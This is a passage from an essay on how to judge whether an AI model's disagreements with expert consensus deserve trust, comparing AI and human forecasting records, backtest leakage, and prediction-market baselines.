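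People who disagree with expert consensus also ask to be trusted, and hardly any have a better-tested record than an AI that has been tested on past reversals. A professor who rejects a guideline may have taken part in only three or four public disputes, too few to measure their accuracy. Redwood Research notes that people who reason in a particular way often left few predictions, but a tester can instruct an AI to reason that way and test it on many old cases.

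Forecasting is an exception, because both people and AI systems have tested records there. Those records suggest caution about backtests. By September 2024 an AI system had a slightly better Brier score than a human crowd on 177 past questions, 0.0934 against 0.0952. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives leakage as one reason to doubt that such results prove AI had caught up with the best human forecasters. On live questions, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) were still modestly ahead in October 2025, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

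Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* followed in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, though the company has an interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

Matching good forecasters is also easier than improving on a consensus. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined questions for which forecasters were given the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Dominus could not show that any of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or AI, beat that price. The market price is probably harder to improve on than a medical guideline, because traders can respond to news within hours, while a guideline may lag the evidence by years. Still, a model can be very accurate even if its departures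 from the accepted estimate add almost nothing.

A clear failure would also be informative, at least for a present-day model, because leakage generally helps a model on old cases. If a frontier model has read how the disputes ended and still can't tell reversals from controls when given the old evidence, its users have little reason to act on its objections to experts today.
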